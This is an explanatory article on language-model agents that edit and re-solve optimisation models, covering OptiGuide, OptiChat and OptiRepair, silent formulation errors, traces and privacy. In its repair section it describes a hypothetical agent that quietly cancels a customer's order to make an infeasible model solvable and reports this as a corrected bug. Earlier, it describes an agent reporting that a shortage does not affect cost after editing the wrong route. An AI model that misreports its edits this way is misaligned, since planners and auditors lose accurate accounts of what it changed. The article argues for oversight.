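# Language-model agents that edit and re-run optimisation models, and why their intermediate steps need to be inspectable

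## Optimisation models, solvers and the agents that edit them

Mathematical optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics for finding the best choice among those that a set of rules allows. Companies and public bodies use it to route trucks, timetable exams, plan production and run power grids. Someone first writes the problem as an optimisation model, which consists of decision variables (the quantities to choose), constraints (conditions the variables must satisfy) and an objective (a quantity to minimise or maximise). A general-purpose program called a solver then looks for the values of the variables that satisfy every constraint and give the best objective value.

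In the lecture slides *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, Udell (2026) calls solvers extremely reliable and says the difficulty lies in modelling, which requires knowledge of the business, mathematics and solver code. Her figures give an idea of who can do this work. Among commercial users of Gurobi, a widely used solver, 81% have advanced degrees, 49% in operations research, the discipline that studies such problems.

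Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the modelling half. An optimisation agent is a language model that can edit an optimisation model, call a solver and explain the result in plain language. Some agents build a model from scratch. Others start from a model that experts have already built and tested, and change it when a planner asks for something new. Ye, Deza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratizing Large-Scale Re-Optimization with LLM-Guided Model Patches* that planners want the second kind because business rules keep changing after experts deliver a model, and every small change otherwise means going back to the experts and waiting.

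### Two plants and three customers

Ye and colleagues illustrate their agent on a problem small enough to check by hand. Plant 1 can supply 20 units of a product and plant 2 can supply 45. Customers 1, 2 and 3 need 12, 15 and 18 units. Shipping one unit from plant 1 to these customers costs 4, 6 and 8, respectively. Shipping one from plant 2 costs 5, 4 and 3.

There are six decision variables, one for each route. Write x₁₂ for the number of units that plant 1 ships to customer 2, and so on. The model is then:

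- Minimise 4x₁₁ + 6x₁₂ + 8x₁₃ + 5x₂₁ + 4x₂₂ + 3x₂₃
- Supply: x₁₁ + x₁₂ + x₁₃ ≤ 20 and x₂₁ + x₂₂ + x₂₃ ≤ 45
- Demand: x₁₁ + x₂₁ ≥ 12, x₁₂ + x₂₂ ≥ 15 and x₁₃ + x₂₃ ≥ 18
- No shipment is negative

Plant 1 sends 12 units to customer 1 at a cost of 48, and plant 2 sends 15 to customer 2 for 60 and 18 to customer 3 for 54. The total of 162 is the lowest possible cost, because every customer buys from its cheaper plant and neither plant runs out.

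This is a linear model. The objective and the constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and the variables can take any value, including fractions.

### Whole numbers, and the meaning of "optimal"

Many real decisions, such as whether a firm opens a warehouse, can't take fractional values. Gurobi's *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Explained* defines a mixed-integer linear model as one that keeps the linear form but requires some variables to be whole numbers.

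Suppose that keeping plant 1 open costs a fixed 15. To model this, we add a variable y that equals 1 if the plant opens and 0 if it stays shut, add 15y to the objective, and change plant 1's supply limit from 20 to 20y. The total cost is 162 + 15 = 177 with plant 1 open and 174 with plant 2 serving everybody, so it is cheaper to shut plant 1.

Trying both values of one such variable is easy, but nobody can try every combination of thousands, so solvers narrow the range in which the optimum can lie. If the solver temporarily ignores the whole-number rule, y can be 0.6 (just enough of plant 1 for customer 1's 12 units) and the cost is 171. No real plan can be cheaper, so 171 is a lower bound. If the best real plan so far is the one costing 177, the optimum lies between 171 and 177. The optimality gap expresses this uncertainty as a fraction. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* defines it as the distance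 between the bound and the best value found, divided by the best value found, which here is 6/177, or about 3.4%. The solver then splits the problem into cases, finds the plan costing 174, raises the bound, and stops once the gap falls below a tolerance that the user can set. A typical tolerance is 0.01%, which means a plan costing a million is at most 100 more expensive than the optimum.

When a run ends, the solver returns a status that describes the outcome. According to Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, "optimal" means the solver has found an optimal solution, subject to tolerances. "Infeasible" means no values satisfy all the constraints. "Unbounded" means the objective can improve indefinitely, usually because somebody has left out a limit. "Time limit" means the solver ran out of time. It may still have found a usable plan, and if so, the gap indicates how good that plan is.

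These statuses describe only the model that the solver received. A solver can report "optimal" for a model that does not match what anyone wanted, and most problems with optimisation agents arise because the status does not reveal this mismatch.

### From a request to a report

In Ye and colleagues' example, a planner types that trucks are short this week, so plant 2 can ship at most 5 units to customer 2. To reply, an agent interprets the request, edits the model, runs the solver, reads the output, retries if something went wrong, and writes a report. Systems divide these steps differently. OptiAgent (Monteiro, Fagundes and colleagues, 2026), built to turn word problems into models, spreads the work over six specialised sub-agents. OptiCycle, from *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has a single language model write code, run it, examine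 the result and revise. Anyone who wants to check the work relies on the record each step leaves.

Interpretation means working out which route, what kind of limit and what number the request refers to. Some systems make the language model write this down. Ye and colleagues' agent lists the plant and customer concerned and adds a one-line summary of the intended change, and OptiAgent restates the whole problem in structured plain language before writing any algebra. An agent that goes straight to code leaves no record of its interpretation, except perhaps in reasoning text, the commentary the language model writes as it works.

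The model edit is the exact change to the mathematics, here a new upper limit, x₂₂ ≤ 5. It is saved either as altered lines of code or as a patch, a short structured record of what changed and to what value.

A solver run produces a log, a status, an objective value and, for mixed-integer models, an optimality gap. It can also produce a copy of the model exactly as the solver received it, if someone has arranged to save one. This copy is useful because there may be no single script that contains the whole model. OptiCycle works in a Python session that persists between turns, so the language model can alter a solver object it created earlier, and the prompt includes only a bounded summary of the earlier turns. By the seventh turn, the optimisation model may be the product of seven successive pieces of code.

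Reading the output means turning the values of the variables, here six shipments, into statements. The values themselves are the artefact to keep.

Agents routinely retry. When Monteiro and colleagues ran OptiAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IndustryOR, a set of 83 problems drawn from industrial cases, the workflow returned to an earlier stage at least once on 51 of them. A single run therefore often contains several versions of the model, and the user hears about only the last one. Suppose the agent misreads the truck shortage as a limit on everything plant 2 ships, and cuts that plant's supply from 45 to 5. The two plants now have 25 units between them against a demand of 45, and the solver returns "infeasible". The agent now knows that something is wrong. Correcting the cap would make the model feasible again, but so would many other edits. *ORLoopBench*, a set of benchmarks on repairing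 broken models, documents that when an agent rewrites the whole model during a repair, the new version can be feasible but solve the wrong problem. To notice this, a reader needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and the changes between them.

The report comes last. It is a few sentences of plain language and the only artefact many users see. The trace is the stored record of everything before the report.

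### One request and three possible edits

Ye and colleagues' agent made the correct edit. The two wrong edits in the table are hypothetical, but both mistakes are easy to imagine, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check on paper.

| Model edit | Solver status | Minimum cost | Shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap plant 2 to customer 2 at 5 (correct) | Optimal | 184 | Plant 1: 10 to customer 1, 10 to customer 2. Plant 2: 2 to customer 1, 5 to customer 2, 18 to customer 3 |
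| Cap plant 2 to customer 1 at 5 (wrong route) | Optimal | 162 | Plant 1: 12 to customer 1. Plant 2: 15 to customer 2, 18 to customer 3 |
| Cut customer 2's demand to 5 (wrong quantity) | Optimal | 122 | Plant 1: 12 to customer 1. Plant 2: 5 to customer 2, 18 to customer 3 |

The correct answer costs 22 more than the original plan. Ten of customer 2's units move to plant 1 at 2 extra each. That uses up plant 1's capacity, so two of customer 1's units move to plant 2 at 1 extra each.

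The agent puts the cap on the wrong route and reports that the truck shortage has no effect on cost. The report is believable because limits often turn out not to matter. The original plan shipped nothing from plant 2 to customer 1, so a cap there changes nothing. A planner who looks at the shipments will catch the mistake, since 15 units are still travelling on a route that can carry 5, but one who looks at the model edit will catch it sooner.

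After cutting the demand, the agent reports a saving of 40. This time the mistake is harder to see in the shipments. Plant 2 sends exactly 5 units to customer 2, as the planner asked, so a check that tests only the requested limit will pass. To find the mistake in the shipments, someone would have to add up everything customer 2 receives and remember that it ordered 15. The model edit shows the mistake in one line, which changes customer 2's demand from 15 to 5.

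The cost alone is also enough to reveal this error. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, point out that an experienced modeller does not re-derive a junior colleague's model from scratch, but asks questions such as whether doubling the budget improves the plan, or why one more truck would make things worse. A cap on a route removes some plans and adds none, so it can never bring the minimum cost below 162, and an answer of 122 must be wrong. The same rule cannot detect the wrong-route edit, because a correct cap can also leave the cost unchanged.

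The example above has only six variables. Ye and colleagues say that deployed models have thousands to millions of variables and constraints, and people won't read through a solution that lists a million shipments. A record of the edit can still be one line long, however large the model is, if the request was small and the agent did only what the planner asked.

### Errors that produce no message

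Both wrong edits are silent formulation errors, which are mistakes in the model that raise no error message, so the solver returns an answer to the wrong problem. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure as one where the code executes without error and returns a solution that the solver accepts, but the model does not have the constraints and objective that the problem description called for. Udell's slides list some common forms, such as the language model leaving out a constraint, or creating a variable with a name like AbsPrice and never tying it to the absolute value of the price.

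Code errors are easy to notice. If the agent misspells a variable or refers to a customer that doesn't exist, the program stops and prints a message with a line number. Infeasible and unbounded models are nearly as easy to notice because the solver reports their status, and for an infeasible model it can also identify a small group of constraints that conflict (an irreducible infeasible subset). Agents handle these signals fairly well: the surrounding software pastes the message into the next prompt, and the language model tries again. A silent formulation error produces no message, so it doesn't trigger another attempt. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes only 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, which suggests that silent errors are not rare.

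### Who reads the record, and why

People inspect an agent's steps for at least three reasons, and they need different things.

The planner has to decide whether to rely on this answer, probably within minutes. She knows the trucks and the customers but may never have seen a constraint written out. Before anyone loads a truck, she needs to see the edit in her own terms ("at most 5 units from plant 2 to customer 2") and the resulting shipments. Ye and colleagues designed their agent so that users can review the edit before the solver runs again.

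The agent's developer already knows that the answer was wrong and wants to find where the error arose. In the wrong-route edit, the language model may have misread the request as concerning customer 1. Or it may have read the request correctly and written the wrong index, an easy mistake in Python, where counting starts at zero and the second customer in a list has index 1. Both errors produce the same cost, status and shipments, so the developer can tell them apart only by comparing the written interpretation with the edit. The distinction matters because a misreading calls for a better prompt, while a wrong index calls for a fixed table of names. Monteiro and colleagues make this kind of debugging a main argument for exposing each stage, and add that it lets developers concentrate on the stages that cause the most errors.

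Organisational oversight can take place months after a change, when an auditor or manager may want to know who asked for a constraint to change, what the agent did in response, whether anyone approved it, and how often the agent alters customer demand when nobody has mentioned demand. Li and Hai describe sound verification as the entry gate for automatically written models in regulated and high-stakes operations. Oversight of this kind needs a complete trace that is kept. A confirmation that appears briefly on the planner's screen may be all she needs, but an auditor cannot consult it later.

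### The case for checking only the answer

A reasonable objection to inspecting intermediate steps is that the path to a correct answer doesn't matter, and a good check on the final answer will catch a wrong one.

Much of the research already judges agents by their final answers. Luo and colleagues score an agent as correct when its objective value matches a reference answer to within a small tolerance, or when it correctly declares the problem infeasible or unbounded. Letting a language model run its code and revise it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 46.47% to 65.21% over nine benchmarks. They also tried OptiState, in which the language model first writes out an explicit formulation and keeps it up to date. This helped some models a great deal (Qwen3.5-4B went from 36.81% to 56.44%) and others not at all (Qwen3-8B slipped from 65.49% to 65.00%). On Qwen3.5-9B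 it added 2.31 percentage points but used 84.2% more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. So explicit intermediate steps take extra computation and do not reliably improve the answers. This is evidence against the argument that they make the language model more accurate, but the experiment did not test whether a written formulation helps a person notice a wrong answer.

Anyone who knew that the correct cost was 184 would immediately reject both 162 and 122, but a planner who knew that would have had no reason to ask. Li and Hai stress that no reference answer is available in deployment, and that matching values can mislead even where one exists. Suppose the planner had asked for a cap of 20 on the route to customer 2. The correct cost is then 162, but a cap of 20 on the wrong route also gives 162. The mistake goes unnoticed until customer 2's demand rises to 25, when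 the correct model gives 212 and the faulty one gives 202.

A better version of the rival view checks the plan instead of the cost. Without reading the edit, a short program can check that the capped route carries no more than 5 units, that the customers receive 12, 15 and 18, and that each plant stays within its supply. These checks would catch both of the wrong edits in the table. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a valid solution as requiring more than an optimal value if the task calls for the decisions themselves.

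A check on the plan does not catch an edit that is too strict. If the agent closes the route to customer 2 instead of capping it at 5, the minimum cost is 199. The plan meets the request, serves every customer and stays within both supplies, but it costs 15 more than it should. The check also requires a written list of conditions, which for a large model means writing much of the model a second time. Defenders of the rival view can answer that a validated model already supplies most of that list, so only the new condition needs writing, and that an agent with a narrow enough set of tools would find it hard to make the more unusual edits. Luo and colleagues grade only the final value or status. They list constraint satisfaction and the equivalence of formulations among the things this grading leaves unchecked, and they recommend that a human verify a generated model before anyone applies it.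 How much a check on the plan would miss depends on how often agents make edits that are too strict, and a score that only counts right and wrong values does not separate those edits from other mistakes.

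## OptiGuide: a language model that writes new constraints to answer what-if questions

Microsoft built OptiGuide in 2023, and it became a common reference point for later optimisation agents. It serves planners who already have a plan from the solver and want to know what would happen if a condition changed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model, GPT-4 at the time, writes a few lines of code that alter an optimisation model engineers have already built, and the solver runs again. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the new plan is used only for comparison with the current one. A wrong answer therefore doesn't move any goods by itself, but it can mislead the person who decides.

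The running example is a coffee company in which three suppliers sell beans to two roasteries, which send light and dark roast to three cafés. The optimisation model has 18 whole-number variables and 11 constraints, and the cheapest plan costs $2,470. In that plan, roastery 1 buys 100 units from supplier 3, and roastery 2 buys 80 from supplier 1 and 50 from supplier 2. A planner asks, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?"

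### From the question to an answer

A component called the coder puts the question into a prompt, together with worked examples (other questions, each with the code that answers it) and documentation for helper functions that engineers have written. The language model replies with code. AutoGen, a toolkit for building systems out of several language-model agents, has published a notebook that re-implements OptiGuide on the coffee example and includes the full output of a run from February 2024. The notebook is not the system that Microsoft's planners use, but it takes its prompts and helper functions directly from OptiGuide. In the recorded run, the language model wrote this edit:

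```python
model.addConstr(x[('supplier1', 'roastery2')] == 0, "prohibit_supplier1_roastery2")
```

The constraint requires supplier 1 to ship zero units to roastery 2, exactly as the planner asked. A reader who has never programmed could probably understand it.

The code then goes to the safeguard, a second call to the language model. Li and colleagues describe the safeguard as a quality-control checkpoint that looks for discrepancies in the code, but the prompt in the notebook is much narrower. It contains the new line of code and a question about whether the line is safe to run, meaning that it is not malicious code that would break security or privacy. The model may reply only SAFE or DANGER. The prompt doesn't include the planner's question. If the language model had banned supplier 2 by mistake, the line would still have been safe to run, and the safeguard could not have detected the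 error.

After approval, a function runs the modified script and returns a short text. If the model is infeasible, the text lists the names of the constraints in an irreducible infeasible subset, the kind of conflict that OptiChat (covered in the next section) explains to users. These names are only useful if they are well chosen, and the worked examples in the prompt name every new constraint "_". If the model solves, the function returns only the objective value and omits the shipments the solver computed.

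In the last step, the interpreter has the language model turn this text into an answer. The prompt includes an instruction to compare the new result with the original one, but the notebook inserts the planner's question instead of the original result. A comment in the code marks this as unfinished.

The language model therefore writes its answer from the question, the original optimisation model, the constraint it proposed and one number. Its input doesn't include the old plan's cost or the new plan's shipments, and doesn't show whether the solver received the constraint. In the paper, the planner also asks to see the new plan and compare it with the previous result, and OptiGuide answers with a drawing of the plan and a cost comparison, neither of which the notebook's answer can include.

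### A constraint that never reached the solver

The planner in the notebook reads in the answer that the total cost is $2,470 "after integrating the constraint" and that no original cost was available for comparison. A planner who remembers that the current plan also costs $2,470 would conclude that the ban adds nothing to the cost.

That conclusion is wrong. Without supplier 1, the only cheap coffee roastery 2 can buy is supplier 2's 50 units. Supplier 1's 80 units go to roastery 1 instead, which costs $1 more per unit. Roastery 1 also takes on 80 units of café 3's coffee, which adds $2 per unit for 30 light units and $3 per unit for 50 dark units. The total increase is $80 + $60 + $150 = $290, so the correct answer is $2,760, about 12% above the current cost.

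The reason is that the solver never received the ban, as its log shows. The original model has 11 constraints, so the model with the ban should have 12. The notebook's log records four solves, all with 11 constraints and the same fingerprint, a code that Gurobi derives from the model's contents.

The error occurs because two functions use the variable name `code` for different things. In the function that sends the new line to the safeguard, `code` is that line, but in the function that runs after approval, it is the entire original script, which the notebook downloaded at the start. The program therefore pasted a second copy of the unmodified model into the first and solved the result. Nothing crashed, and the solver correctly reported an optimal solution.

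This fault is in the re-implementation, and there is no evidence that Microsoft's own system shares it. AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, publishes a newer version of the notebook that uses GPT-5 and still contains the same line. A better language model wouldn't fix the fault, since the constraint in the recorded run was already correct.

This case weakens the argument that people should inspect the model edit. A planner who read the edit would have found nothing wrong with it, and the safeguard's verdict was also right. The mistake is visible only in what the solver received or returned. A developer could compare the number of constraints before and after the edit, or write a one-line test that the new plan ships nothing from supplier 1 to roastery 2. Sceptics of step-by-step inspection prefer checks on the plan, like the second test, and here it works better than reading the edit. However, it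 needs the shipments, which the function discards.

### Showing or hiding the backend

Users can choose whether OptiGuide displays what Li and colleagues call the "thoughts" that occur in its backend. In their illustration, a planner asks whether café 2 can have exclusive use of roastery 1. OptiGuide displays a remark that this requires Python code, a loop that sets roastery 1's shipments to the other two cafés to zero, and the new cost of $2,570. The final answer reports a cost increase of about 4% and includes an offer to adopt the change for future plans.

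It helps to show the code here because the request has two readings. The planner may mean that roastery 1 serves only café 2, or she may also mean that café 2 buys only from roastery 1. Li and colleagues treat these as separate types of question in their test material. With the coffee data, both readings cost $2,570 because café 2 gets all its coffee from roastery 1 anyway. The planner therefore can't tell from the cost which rule she is about to adopt, but she can tell from the loop, which restricts roastery 1 and places no limit on café 2.

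The "thoughts" mix reasoning text, code and results, which deserve different amounts of trust. In the notebook run, the language model's commentary suggests inserting the constraint at a point in the script before the shipment variables are created. The program instead chooses the insertion point by a fixed rule, so anyone reconstructing the run from the commentary would put the constraint in the wrong place. An interface that displays an edit to the optimisation model should take it from the script that ran, because the language model's message contains only a proposal.

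In the paper's appendix, the team reports that asking the language model to reason step by step didn't help it write complex code, and that helper functions worked better. They guessed that one mistake early in the reasoning spoils everything after it. They did find that having the system return intermediate results made it easier to debug. This advice was for developers, and the paper reports no measurements of how many planners switched the display on or whether it helped them notice mistakes.

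### What the privacy claim covers

Storing and displaying more steps means more people and systems handle the company's data. Li and colleagues argue that OptiGuide preserves privacy because domain-specific data stays in the solver or the database and never goes to the language model. A company can keep its input data from the model by putting only names, examples and documentation in the prompt. GPT-4 doesn't need to know what the beans cost to write a constraint on the route from supplier 1 to roastery 2.

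It is much harder to keep the outputs private. According to the paper, OptiGuide feeds the output logs back to the language model, which analyses them and writes the answer. The model can't work out that the cost rises from $2,470 to $2,570 without receiving both figures, and costs and shipments can be as confidential as supplier prices. So the claim that data never reaches the language model is too strong. The notebook doesn't protect the inputs either, because its prompt contains the full script, including every capacity, every price and each café's demand. That is harmless for an invented coffee company, but a business that copied the example with its own numbers would send all of them to the model's provider.

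By 2025 the claim was more cautious. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original paper, write that designers aim to keep proprietary data separate, but that this "might not be fully possible" when a query needs user-specific data for context.

A function that returns only the objective value reveals little to the provider, but the language model then can't describe the plan. Returning every shipment gives the model more to work with but also reveals more to the provider. The notebook gives no reason for returning so little, and privacy may have had nothing to do with it. One way to ease the trade-off is to show people the shipments without sending them to the language model. The program can copy them directly from the solver to the planner's screen and keep the full trace on the company's own machines. Microsoft is in an easier position than most companies because OptiGuide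 reaches GPT-4 through Azure OpenAI, a service on Microsoft's own cloud.

Privacy also matters inside the company. In another of the paper's examples, a planner asks for the name of supplier 1's contact person. The language model writes a database query, the safeguard flags sensitive information, and the system requests an administrator's approval. That protection does little if every developer can open a trace containing the approved result. The trace needs access rules at least as strict as those on the data it contains, so some reviewers will have to work from a redacted version.

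### How Microsoft scored the answers

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five scenarios: choosing where to build facilities, distributing several products through a network, assigning workers, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, and the coffee company example. They generated questions from templates such as "What if we prohibit shipping from X to Y?", filled in the names at random and had a GPT model rephrase some of them. Each template produced a set of related questions, usually 10 to 30, and a model passed a set only if it answered every question correctly. GPT-4 passed 93% of the sets on average.

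This rule is strict, but the test conditions were favourable. GPT-4 scored 93% when the worked examples in the prompt came from the same set as the test question. For example, it might see code that bans one route and then have to ban another. The best result was 84% when the examples came from other sets, and 59% with no examples. A planner with an unusual question is closer to having examples from other sets, or none, than to having examples from the same set.

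The researchers graded the final answer and did not require the code to match their own, because different code can give the same result. Their example is closing a route, either by adding a constraint that sets its shipments to zero or by raising its shipping cost to 10 billion per unit. Both edits keep shipments off the route as long as there is an alternative. If there isn't one, the first edit makes the model infeasible, while the second produces an "optimal" solution at an absurd cost. Grading by the answer is fair to correct code that differs from the researchers' own, but it also gives full marks to edits that would fail under other conditions.

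GPT-4 had up to three attempts at each question, but it could retry only after an evident error, such as a crash or invalid syntax. Silent formulation errors therefore probably make up a good part of the remaining failures. The paper doesn't break the failures down, but it lists "undetected mistakes" among OptiGuide's limitations. The team saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because of string matching mistakes. If the data contains "supplier1" and the language model writes a loop that closes every route from "Supplier 1", the loop finds no match and adds no constraint, so the solver returns $2,470 again.

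All of these scores are for GPT-4 and an older model, text-davinci-003, as they were in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often a current language model would write the wrong constraint.

### OptiGuide at Azure

Microsoft deployed OptiGuide in the system that assigns servers to the data centres of Azure, its cloud business. The system's optimisation model takes about 500 MB of input data, and in 2023 the Gurobi solver solved it every hour. Before OptiGuide, more than three operators had to coordinate the investigation of a single what-if question, and an on-call engineer had to inspect the plan.

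*Microsoft Cloud Supply Chain*, an account by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes trust as the challenge that remained once the optimisation worked, because planners wanted to know why the system had chosen one supplier over another. It reports that OptiGuide cut the average response time to their questions from 2.5 days to near real time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that planners save around 23% of the time they spend investigating fulfilment decisions. INFORMS (2026), announcing Microsoft's 2026 Franz Edelman Award for this work, describes this as a 23% cut in the fulfilment team's workload. The narrower claim is safer to use, since investigation is only part of the team's work.

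The deployed system was about 90% accurate, according to Simchi-Levi and colleagues. They say that responses became faster without a loss of accuracy, but they don't report how many of the wrong answers planners noticed, or what happened when nobody did. This matters more as engineers leave the process, because the on-call engineer who used to inspect the plan, though slow and expensive, could also catch errors. The developers of Microsoft's *OptiGuide* warn in its code repository that practitioners must critically assess what the system produces, which is hard for a planner who is given only a cost and two sentences of explanation.

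Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks to dock a delivery fifteen days earlier, which could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. The language model may choose the wrong meaning and write code that correctly implements it. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest training users to ask more precise questions or having the system ask for clarification.

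*Microsoft Transforms its Cloud Supply Chain with Optimization and Generative AI*, by Lee, Mellou and colleagues, describes Microsoft's current assistant as based on the OptiGuide framework. The deployment covers only the most common what-if questions, and the interface lists the types it supports. Simchi-Levi and colleagues advise companies to have well-defined interfaces that a language model can call before they attempt this kind of system. OptiGuide's helper functions were an early step towards such interfaces. Several later research systems go further and don't let the language model write free code. Instead, it chooses from a fixed set of tools or fills in a patch, and ordinary software makes the change.

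## Repairing a model that has no solution: OptiChat and OptiRepair

Suppose plant 2 in the two-plant example shuts for a week. Plant 1 can ship 20 units, but the three customers have ordered 12, 15 and 18, a total of 45, so the solver returns "infeasible". Given such a model, the research system OptiChat explains the conflict and calculates how much a limit would have to change, mostly using functions its developers wrote in advance. OptiRepair, another research system, chooses the repair itself and then runs automatic tests on the resulting plan.

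### Three conflicts in one shortage

An irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, but can if we remove any one of them. To shut plant 2, we set its supply limit to zero. Customers 1 and 2 alone want 27 units, so their two demand constraints conflict with the supply limits of 20 and 0. These four constraints, together with the rule that no shipment is negative, form an IIS. If we remove customer 2's order, plant 1 can serve customer 1. If we remove either supply limit, the plants can serve both customers.

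Customers 1 and 3 want 30 units, and customers 2 and 3 want 33, so each of these pairs produces another IIS.

Solvers usually report one IIS at a time. Suppose the solver first reports the conflict between the orders of customers 1 and 2, and the agent cuts customer 2's order from 15 to 8. That pair now needs exactly 20 units, but the model is still infeasible. The solver then reports the conflict between customers 1 and 3, and the agent cuts customer 3's order from 18 to 8. Every pair now fits, but the three orders total 28 units, so the next IIS contains all three. The agent cancels the rest of customer 3's order, and the solver returns "optimal" with a cost of 96.

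The cuts of 7, 10 and 8 add up to 25, the gap between demand and supply, so no smaller total would have been enough. But which customers lost those units depended on the conflict the solver happened to report first and on the order the agent decided to cut.

### Who goes short

Here are five edits that all make the solver return "optimal":

| Repair | Units to customers 1, 2 and 3 | Minimum cost |
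|---|---|---|
| Delete the orders of customers 2 and 3 | 12, 0, 0 | 48 |
| Fill customer 1's order, then as much as possible of customer 2's | 12, 8, 0 | 96 |
| Give everyone the same share of their order | 5.3, 6.7, 8 | about 125 |
| Fill customer 3's order, then as much as possible of customer 1's | 2, 0, 18 | 152 |
| Raise plant 1's capacity by 25 | 12, 15, 18 | 282 |

Deleting constraints gives the lowest cost but is the worst repair, because it leaves 8 units of capacity idle while two customers get nothing. It is tempting because removing any constraint in an IIS always breaks that IIS. The planner or her managers have to choose among the other four repairs, because the choice depends on facts outside the model, such as whether customer 3 is a hospital, what the contracts promise, or whether plant 1 can add a night shift.

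An agent can make this choice without telling anyone. It might report that it corrected the demand figures that made the model infeasible, and that the minimum cost is now 96. The planner would read this as a bug fix and a saving of 66 on last week's 162, but the agent has cancelled a customer's order.

*ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for building optimisation models, separates two causes of infeasibility. The agent should try again if the cause is a modelling error, such as the one in the first section, where a misread truck shortage cut all of plant 2's supply. If the data or the rules contain a real contradiction, it should tell the user and stop. The tool doesn't yet make this distinction and retries after every infeasible result. The paper only proposes the classifier that would separate the two causes.

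Such a classifier would need more than the solver's output, because the IIS is the same whether a plant has really shut or someone has entered its capacity as zero by mistake.

### OptiChat: the user says what may change

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system for people who use an optimisation model but didn't build it. An expert supplies the model as a Python script. Before the conversation starts, a language model writes a plain description of each component. If the optimisation model is infeasible, the software also computes an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a minimal set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, and the language model explains the conflict and recommends what to adjust. Its prompt restricts it to quantities that people can change in practice, so it may suggest hiring more workers but not changing a molecular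 weight.

OptiChat then answers most of the user's questions with four predefined functions. These restore feasibility, look up data or results, measure how sensitive the best cost is to small changes, and re-solve the model after a change of a stated size. The language model picks the function and fills in its arguments, such as the name of a parameter and which plant it refers to. It writes code when a function fails. It also writes code for "why not" questions, such as why the plan doesn't use supplier 1, because a fixed set of functions can't anticipate every alternative a user might propose. For these questions, the code adds a constraint that forces the alternative.

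The feasibility function adds slack variables, which measure how far each limit would have to move, and has the solver find the smallest total movement. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the user chooses to change the maximum production capacities and asks how much they must change to make the model solvable. The solver calculates that the first facility needs at least 50 more units.

This division of labour only partly settles the two-plant case. If the planner says that capacity may change, the function can calculate that plant 1 needs 25 more units. If she says that orders may change, it minimises u₁ + u₂ + u₃, where each u is the number of units a customer goes without. The minimum is 25, but every way of dividing the 25 missing units among the customers gives the same total, so the solver returns whichever it reaches first. The slacks could carry different weights, as the journal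 version of *OptiChat* mentions, but someone would have to choose them. For example, if each unit missing from customer 3's order counted double, the solver would take all 25 from the other two.

Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 24 optimisation models from fields such as manufacturing and energy, with about 1,000 variables on average. They recruited 29 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with experience in optimisation, who helped write 172 questions with answers. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or o3 as the language model, OptiChat answered 89.7% of the questions about infeasibility correctly. When the team removed the predefined functions and left the language model to write all the code, accuracy on these questions fell to 0% with GPT-4.1 and 33.3% with o3. Accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to 0% with both models.

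These results support using fixed functions for tasks that need specialist methods, at least with language models from 2025. The functions gave little or no advantage on what-if questions. Without them, GPT-4.1 dropped only from 84.6% to 82.1%, and o3 improved from 87.2% to 92.3%.

Except for the "why not" questions, the team marked an answer correct if the language model had chosen the right function and arguments. They could do this because they never saw it misreport the output of a correct call. So a user who could see the call would have most of what she needed to check the answer. But the prompt for the final explanation tells the language model to summarise the technical feedback because the user can't see it, and to be brief because too much information may distract people.

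Showing users the call matters more as language models improve. Syntax errors, such as code that crashed or an index that didn't exist, made up 46.8% of GPT-4.1's errors but only 10% of o3's. Another 65% of o3's errors were logic errors, where the call or the constraint was valid but did not match what the user meant. In the two-plant case, the language model could raise the capacity of the wrong plant, which a user might notice if they could see the plant's name.

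### OptiRepair: the agent chooses the repair

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) gives the agent more freedom. Its test problems are supply chains with two to five stages, from a factory down to a retailer, planned over 12 to 24 periods. The optimisation model sets how much each stage orders to minimise the cost of holding stock plus the cost of serving customers late.

The researchers generated 976 problems by taking solvable models and damaging each one in a known way. For example, they might set the retailer's capacity far below demand or flip a sign. Nine of the ten kinds of damage make the model infeasible. They kept 284 problems for testing and used the rest for training.

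In phase 1, the agent receives a description of the intended model, the solver status and the IIS. It can ask for diagnostic information, relax or drop a constraint, or change a limit or a cost. The solver runs again after each edit, for up to 20 turns. There is no undo command, so an edit that doesn't help stays in the model. The agent can reset a limit by hand, but it can't restore a dropped constraint. By the end, the model may differ from the original in several places, including some that had nothing to do with the conflict.

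Once the solver returns "optimal", phase 2 tests the plan against five properties from inventory theory:

- Stock at each stage stays fairly steady. Its standard deviation may be at most twice its mean.
- Orders do not swing much more than customer demand does. The variance of each upstream stage's orders may be at most three times that of demand.
- The retailer does not hold a meaningful amount of stock while the stages above it hold almost none.
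- Holding costs do not rise from the retailer towards the factory, and the costs in the model match the specification.
- Orders do not jump from one period to the next by five times their average size or more.

If a plan fails, the agent receives a written explanation and has up to three rounds to correct the model.

The 22 general-purpose language models restored feasibility in 27.6% of the test problems on average. The best two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached about 54%. Two much smaller models that the researchers trained on this task reached 97.2%. The 27.6% average may overstate how well the general-purpose models repair infeasible problems, because 30 of the 284 problems contain the one kind of damage that leaves the optimisation model solvable, and the recovery rate counts any run that ends in "optimal". On the problems that were infeasible, their average was probably closer to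 20%.

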